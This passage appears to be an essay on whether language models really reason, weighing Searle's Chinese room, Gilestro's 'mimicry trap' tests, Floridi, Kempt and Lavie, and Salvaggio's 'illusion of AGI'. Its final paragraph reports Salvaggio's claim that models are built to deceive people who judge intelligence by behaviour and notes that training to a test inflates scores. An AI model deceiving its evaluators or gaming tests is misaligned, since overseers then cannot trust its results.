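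Searle has a separate argument for something like step 2, based on *intentionality*, a thought's property of being about something. He points out that the same program can run on very different things, even a computer built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. He also imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce the right answers in Chinese, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If the pipes run the right program and still understand nothing, the program can't be enough for understanding.

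That follows if the pipes really understand nothing. Searle supports this partly by calling stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff", which nearly assumes what he needs to prove. Someone who thinks the right pattern of steps is enough for understanding will say that the pipes do understand, even though that sounds strange. Our intuitions about what such a system could do may also be unreliable, since it would need something like a hundred trillion valves.

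His conclusion is also narrower than the one people often attribute to him. In the 1980 article, Searle denies only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He says that machines can think, because brains are machines. He accepts that an artificial brain could think if it were enough like ours, and that Martians with a different chemistry might. He even allows that a digital computer can think, in the sense that people can be described as running programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a broader aim, which is to show that digital computers cannot possibly understand language or think.

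Searle adds that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers that match the brain's. He means this to be trivial, since whatever does what brains do must be able to do it. He doesn't identify the powers, so we can't use the principle to determine whether a chip has them.

### Storms, sums and chess

Other properties don't depend on what a thing is made of. A phone simulating a pocket calculator gives the actual sum of 47 and 38. A person who loses to a chess program has lost a game of chess, even if the pieces were only pixels. Checkmate depends on how the pieces are arranged under the rules, unlike a coat's wetness, which requires liquid.

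Reasoning could belong with either group. If it only means moving by steps that depend on what follows from what, it looks more like chess. If a reasoner must also experience an argument as compelling, reasoning may be more like wetness. Comparing reasoning to a storm can't settle this, because people choose that comparison when they already think that reasoning is like wetness. The reverse argument, that simulated reasoning is real reasoning because a simulated chess game is a real game, has the same problem, since it assumes that reasoning is like chess.

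Searle says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities but no intentionality". In his view, a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. So even he accepts that a machine made of different material from a brain can get from numerals to the right numeral, and denies only that it knows what the numerals stand for. If someone can reason that Tom has a dax without knowing what a dax is, Searle's argument does not rule out that kind of reasoning in a machine. It would do so only with the further assumption that a reasoner must understand what the premises mean.

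He considers the reply that minds are a special case because brains and computers both process information, while storms don't. He answers that if "processing information" includes knowing what the information means, computers don't do it. If it doesn't, then stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes do it too, since an observer can describe each as taking something in, transforming it and putting something out.

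The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. An observer could perhaps label the states of a stomach so that one digested lunch counts as a proof. But to make each of the next thousand lunches count as a correct proof of a new theorem, the observer would have to work out the proofs first and choose the labels to fit. Nobody has to do that with a theorem-proving program, whose symbols keep the same interpretation from one problem to the next. This difference between the program and a stomach doesn't depend on the observer, though it doesn't show that the program understands its symbols.

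Searle also used wetness to make a separate point about parts and wholes. No single water molecule is wet, but a glassful of them is, and he thought that minds arise from neurons in a similar way. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, describes his view that minds are emergent properties of neural activity and that no single neuron has mentality. This point gives no reason to think that computers can't reason.

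Gilestro makes a similar point against the Chinese room. No single part of the brain understands language, not even Broca's area, which handles grammar, but the whole person does. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can't reason because each of its operations is only arithmetic. It doesn't answer the storm argument, because even the whole simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

### When an imitation produces results

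A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a correct proof written by a program imitating a mathematician is still a proof that other people can check and use. Kempt and Lavie rely on this difference in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, where they count imitated reasoning as reasoning because it can produce new information.

They concede more to the critics than their title suggests. They say that the models lack understanding, grounding and common sense, and that their reasoning is brittle. They also claim only that simulated reasoning covers part of what people do when they reason. So they agree with Searle that the programs don't understand, but deny that reasoning requires understanding. Their main support is that people often use a rule of thumb without grasping the principle behind it, and learn to reason partly by imitating others.

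Their definition is the weak point because it lets reasoning be "purely behavioral" but also requires an intellectual capacity of one's own. Block's lookup-table machine would solve problems as well as a person for an hour. If it lacks an intellectual capacity of its own, then how a system works matters and reasoning isn't purely behavioral. If it has one, then searching a list counts as reasoning, which few people will accept. A useful result doesn't show what kind of process produced it. Their better evidence is that reasoning models use their own text to correct themselves. That is a claim about process, and experiments on the written steps can test it.

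Kempt and Lavie also object to the parrot metaphor on practical grounds. They say that a fundamental difference between human and machine speech doesn't make the machine's speech worse, and that people who think of a model as a parrot may underestimate the risks of using it. They may be right about this even if the models don't reason.

### Four checks for a hidden premise

A speaker may rely on step 2 of the storm argument without stating it. Four checks help to find out.

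One way to check a claim about mimicry is to delete "real", "genuine" and "mere" and see whether anything testable remains. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to "true logical reasoning". Without "true", the claim is still that models match patterns instead of using logic, which one can test by changing the names in a problem. But "it solves the problem, but it isn't genuine reasoning" becomes "it solves the problem, but it isn't reasoning", and the listener still doesn't know what is missing. As Gilestro explains, to say that a system mimics reasoning is to say that its output resembles a reasoner's but the system lacks some further property. If the speaker can't name that property, "mimics" means no more than "does the same thing as". Sometimes the speaker can name it. For example, "genuine" might mean "not memorised",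 in which case the speaker should say that.

Replacing "reasoning" with "addition" can help find the hidden premise in such a claim. "It only manipulates symbols, so it isn't really reasoning" becomes "It only manipulates symbols, so it isn't really adding," which most people would reject when said of the chip machine. The speaker then has to explain how reasoning differs from addition, and the explanation will usually contain the premise. The explanation may be a good one, so the substitution doesn't refute the premise. For example, "It feels nothing, so it isn't adding" is absurd, but "It feels nothing, so it isn't grieving" is not, and reasoning might be more like grieving in this respect.

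Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, puts the "stochastic parrot" sentence next to a similar one about people, which says that a human brain, contrary to how it may seem when people talk, is a system for firing neurons. Almost everyone thinks that these firings do produce meaning, so a true description of what a system does at the lowest level doesn't show what it can't do. One way to check whether a speaker objects to a model's procedure or its material is to suppose that a patch of someone's brain reached its conclusions by exactly the same procedure. A speaker who says that this person would also be matching patterns objects to the procedure, while one who says that the person would be reasoning objects to the material.

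The neurons have to carry out the steps themselves. Searle says that a person who memorises the program's rules and follows them is made of the right material but learns no Chinese. That case is different because the person is following instructions, as one might follow a recipe without knowing what the dish is. If the neurons carried out the steps themselves, Searle could accept that the brain understood, but he would attribute this to its causal powers and not to the program. Gilestro proposes a related exercise that changes the model's history instead of its material. He imagines that the same model arrived on an alien probe and nobody knew that engineers had trained it to predict text. He expects that many readers would give it more credit. That would be reasonable, since he agrees that a system's history is evidence about how it works, but the history matters less once researchers can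 examine the workings directly.

**Readers can ask which result would count against the claim.** A critic might name a test score or an experiment inside the network, such as the one where replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California made it answer "Sacramento". If no result would count, the critic may be relying on a definition or a view about what machines are. That isn't dishonest, but the critic shouldn't present either as a finding.

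The table applies the checks to four phrases. The third comes from a 2023 paper by Luciano Floridi, as Gilestro quotes it.

| Phrase | After deletion | Said of addition | In neurons | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning" (2024) | Models match patterns instead of using logic | True of the table machine | Still pattern matching | A general rule inside the model, or steady success when names and numbers change |
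| "Haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms (2021) | Nothing to delete | False of a machine that carries | Still stitching | Internal states that track what the text describes and affect what comes next |
| "Lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability" (2023) | Nothing to delete | A machine can add without understanding numbers | Depends on what "understanding" requires | Nothing specified, according to Gilestro |
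| "It's merely simulating reasoning" (a common remark) | It's simulating reasoning | A simulated calculator adds | Many speakers would drop the claim | Usually nothing |

The first two phrases don't depend on the comparison to a simulated storm, but the fourth nearly always does. The third is harder to classify because its author gives two kinds of support for it.

### Failures that support nothing

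According to Gilestro, Floridi argues that language models have no intelligence because intelligence requires processing meanings, and the models work statistically on the form of texts, not their meaning. Gilestro reports that the same 2023 paper also cited the models' brittleness, their mistakes in simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

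These failures can't support the conclusion if it already follows from the definition of intelligence and the description of how models work. A model that stopped making mistakes would still work on form and would still lack intelligence. This can be put more exactly. Let $H$ be the claim that a system doesn't reason, $F$ the result that it fails some test, and $S$ the result that it succeeds. Then:

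$$P(H) = P(H \mid F)\,P(F) + P(H \mid S)\,P(S)$$

A person's present confidence in $H$ is an average of what it would be after a failure and what it would be after a success. If a failure would raise it, a success must lower it. For example, say someone is 80% confident and thinks failure and success are equally likely. If a failure would make them 90% confident, a success must make them 70% confident. If a success wouldn't change their confidence, a failure can't raise it.

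Floridi could reply that the failures support his description of the models, not his definition. A system that grasped meanings would presumably make fewer silly mistakes, so the mistakes are some evidence that models work only on form. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the description testable, so the models' later successes count against it. Gilestro says that Floridi instead changed his criteria from performance to mechanism.

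Anyone who cites a failed puzzle faces the same question of whether a success would count as evidence. Shojaee and colleagues could accept one, since an ordinary program would pass their Tower of Hanoi test. But if a reader cites their results and then dismisses a later model's success as only a better simulation, that reader's view never depended on the puzzle.

### Consciousness, life and having a stake

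Other people state their substrate view openly and don't cite puzzles. They may hold that thinking requires consciousness, life, or having something to lose.

The argument from consciousness starts from the experience of following a proof. Someone can read and agree with each line without seeing why the conclusion holds, and then suddenly see it. Perhaps reasoning consists in seeing that the premises support the conclusion, and seeing is an experience. But people seem to work some things out without being aware of it, as when someone gives up on a problem and wakes up with the answer.

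Evidence about people could therefore bear on this view. Gilestro describes patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When the word "walk" appeared only to the right half, one patient got up and walked. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink. That answer came from the left half, which controls speech and hadn't seen the word. The case doesn't show that the right half was unconscious, but if researchers found clear cases of people drawing conclusions without any awareness, someone who holds this view would have to deny that those people reasoned.

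Someone who believes that only living things can think might argue that brains exist to keep bodies alive, so a thing with no life to maintain has no purpose for thinking. That may explain why animals came to reason, but it doesn't show that only living things can. Hearts also exist to keep bodies alive, and a mechanical pump can do a heart's work. Anyone making this argument has to show why reasoning is unlike pumping, for instance by identifying something metabolism contributes to an inference. Searle calls a similar question empirical and compares it to whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. The comparison only partly helps, because chemists can agree on what photosynthesis produces and then look for other ways to produce it, while people who disagree about reasoning disagree about what would count as producing it.

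We often trust people's reasoning more when they have no stake in the outcome, which is a problem for the view that a thinker needs one. A judge, for example, shouldn't own shares in the company on trial. A defender of the view can answer that the judge still cares about getting the case right and would be ashamed of a careless mistake. This improves the view, but the defender still has to say what caring is. A machine could care if caring means that errors change how a system behaves afterwards. If it means that errors feel bad, the view is now a claim about consciousness.

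Benchmark scores can't settle whether these views are true. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires consciousness can accept that an unconscious machine might get every answer right, so in the notation above $P(H \mid S)$, $P(H \mid F)$ and $P(H)$ are all equal. A relevant argument would start from cases that both sides accept, such as sleepers, judges and mechanical pumps, and show what the view implies about them. Scores are relevant only if the view also implies a prediction, for example that a system with nothing to lose will always abandon long plans.

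### Gilestro's checklist

Gilestro is more critical of claims that no result could disprove, which he calls the *mimicry trap*. Someone is convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, sees it do something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, and reclassifies the behaviour as imitation. He offers seven tests for the trap. In the later of two versions of his paper, failing any of the first three is enough to reject an argument, while the other four matter only as part of a pattern.

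| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? |
| Ontological precedence | Does the conclusion follow from what the thing is? |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? |
| Goal-post | Did the criteria change after a system met them? |
| Mechanism | Is the objection about how and not what? |
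| Contamination | Does having learned something count against the learner? |

The tests work well on the remark that a model is merely simulating, but less well on several of the claims Gilestro applies them to, because those claims are testable.

His treatment of the parrot is the clearest example. He marks both the continued use of "stochastic parrot" and the argument that models only predict the next token as unfalsifiable. But he presents Othello-GPT and other experiments as evidence against these accounts, and in the earlier version he complains that people keep using the parrot despite "systematic disconfirmation". Evidence can't disconfirm a claim that no evidence could count against. He could say that the claim was testable and that some people now refuse to give it up. That would be a fair criticism of those people, but his tests are supposed to sort arguments.

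He makes a similar mistake with a 2023 essay by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors. By his account, they argue that language models can't understand because they match statistical patterns and don't use rules of grammar. He objects that no output could change their conclusion. That may be true, but a finding that the network applies general rules of grammar could, because their stated reason would then be false.

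Gilestro also discusses a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues in which models and people judged whether news sources were reliable. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless called the models' success an illusion of knowledge, because they thought it came from word associations. Gilestro is right that they judge the models more harshly than the people. But the claim about word associations is an ordinary claim about mechanism, and it can be tested. One could give a model articles without the outlet's name, or rewrite an unreliable outlet's story in the style of a respected newspaper, and see whether the model's judgement follows the style or the content.

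The two versions of his paper treat leaked test problems differently. In the earlier one, he calls the objection that a model may have seen the answers "unfalsifiable by design", but a few pages later he praises researchers who tested it. They ran a Gemini-based system on 700 open problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős, found five apparently new solutions, and searched the system's written reasoning for signs that it had copied them. In the later version, he resolves this inconsistency by rightly distinguishing checks for leaked problems, which he supports, from a blanket refusal to count any success.

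The later version also improves his treatment of substrate views. Earlier, he had called the alternatives to his account of intelligence unfalsifiable and therefore outside rational inquiry. But his account defines intelligence as achieving goals flexibly in many environments, and no experiment could refute that definition either. He now asks rivals only to say which further property they require and what would show that it is present. He also accepts that someone can hold that meaning requires a body, or a place in social life, without falling into the trap.

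### The comparison with Phillis Wheatley

Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poems in her teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish them because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that she was the author. The statement appeared in her book the next year. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet".

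Gilestro says that the comparison concerns only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about AI. The form is similar in some ways, since in both cases somebody accepts that the work exists but denies that its producer has the ability it seems to show. But the printers' claim was testable, and Wheatley refuted it. Jefferson's claim was different. Gilestro reads him as conceding that the poems were good, yet Jefferson also called them "below the dignity of criticism", which sounds like a judgement of their quality that anyone could dispute by reading them.

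Wheatley's critics also had no other explanation for her poems once she had shown that she wrote them, and everyone knew that human beings could write poetry. With a language model, there are sometimes real alternatives, such as a memorised answer, and researchers have found cases where they are correct. Jefferson's form of argument can also be sound. Someone who says that a music box produces a waltz but isn't a composer accepts the performance and denies the ability because of what the thing is. They are right, and they can explain why by opening the box and pointing to the pins that fix each note. Jefferson had no such evidence about Wheatley. The comparison is a good reason to ask critics of language models for evidence of this kind, but it can't show that they have none.

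### Behaving as if

In early 2026, a commentary in the journal *Nature* declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the commentary's definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, which a calculator or a chess program lacks. Depth means strong performance in those areas. Test results clearly matter under this definition, but a critic like Searle would reject the definition itself, so the results can't show that he is wrong.

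Salvaggio replies that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves *as if* it knows the law, and that saying it knows the law is a further inference. This is also true of a law student, whose examiners see only her answers. Salvaggio therefore needs a difference between the model and the student, and he suggests one when he says that current systems don't value truth. If he means that they invent court cases, he is making a claim about reliability, which is that models don't behave as if they know the law. That contradicts his claim that they do, which appears within a sentence or two of it.

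He treats programming differently. Code either runs or doesn't, so he accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can, which makes coding like chess rather than rain. He doesn't explain why reasoning should be different. Debugging involves ruling out possible causes one by one, so it is odd to say that a machine really codes but only behaves as if it were ruling out causes.

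His stronger examples involve experience. No amount of skill with words would give a model the experience of a police baton in its back, and he thinks a machine can offer a lonely person language but not presence. In both cases, the words matter because of who is speaking. Similarly, a witness's statement has value as testimony only because the witness was there. But a reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, so his examples support a claim about testimony and comfort, not one about reasoning.

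Salvaggio also argues that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular, because engineers design language models to deceive people who judge intelligence by behaviour. The warning about reusing tests is a good one. If developers train a model to do well on a test, its score becomes weaker evidence of any wider ability, so evaluators should use problems that the developers never had. The claim about deception fits a model trained to please human judges better than one trained against a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows, whether or not the text sounds human.
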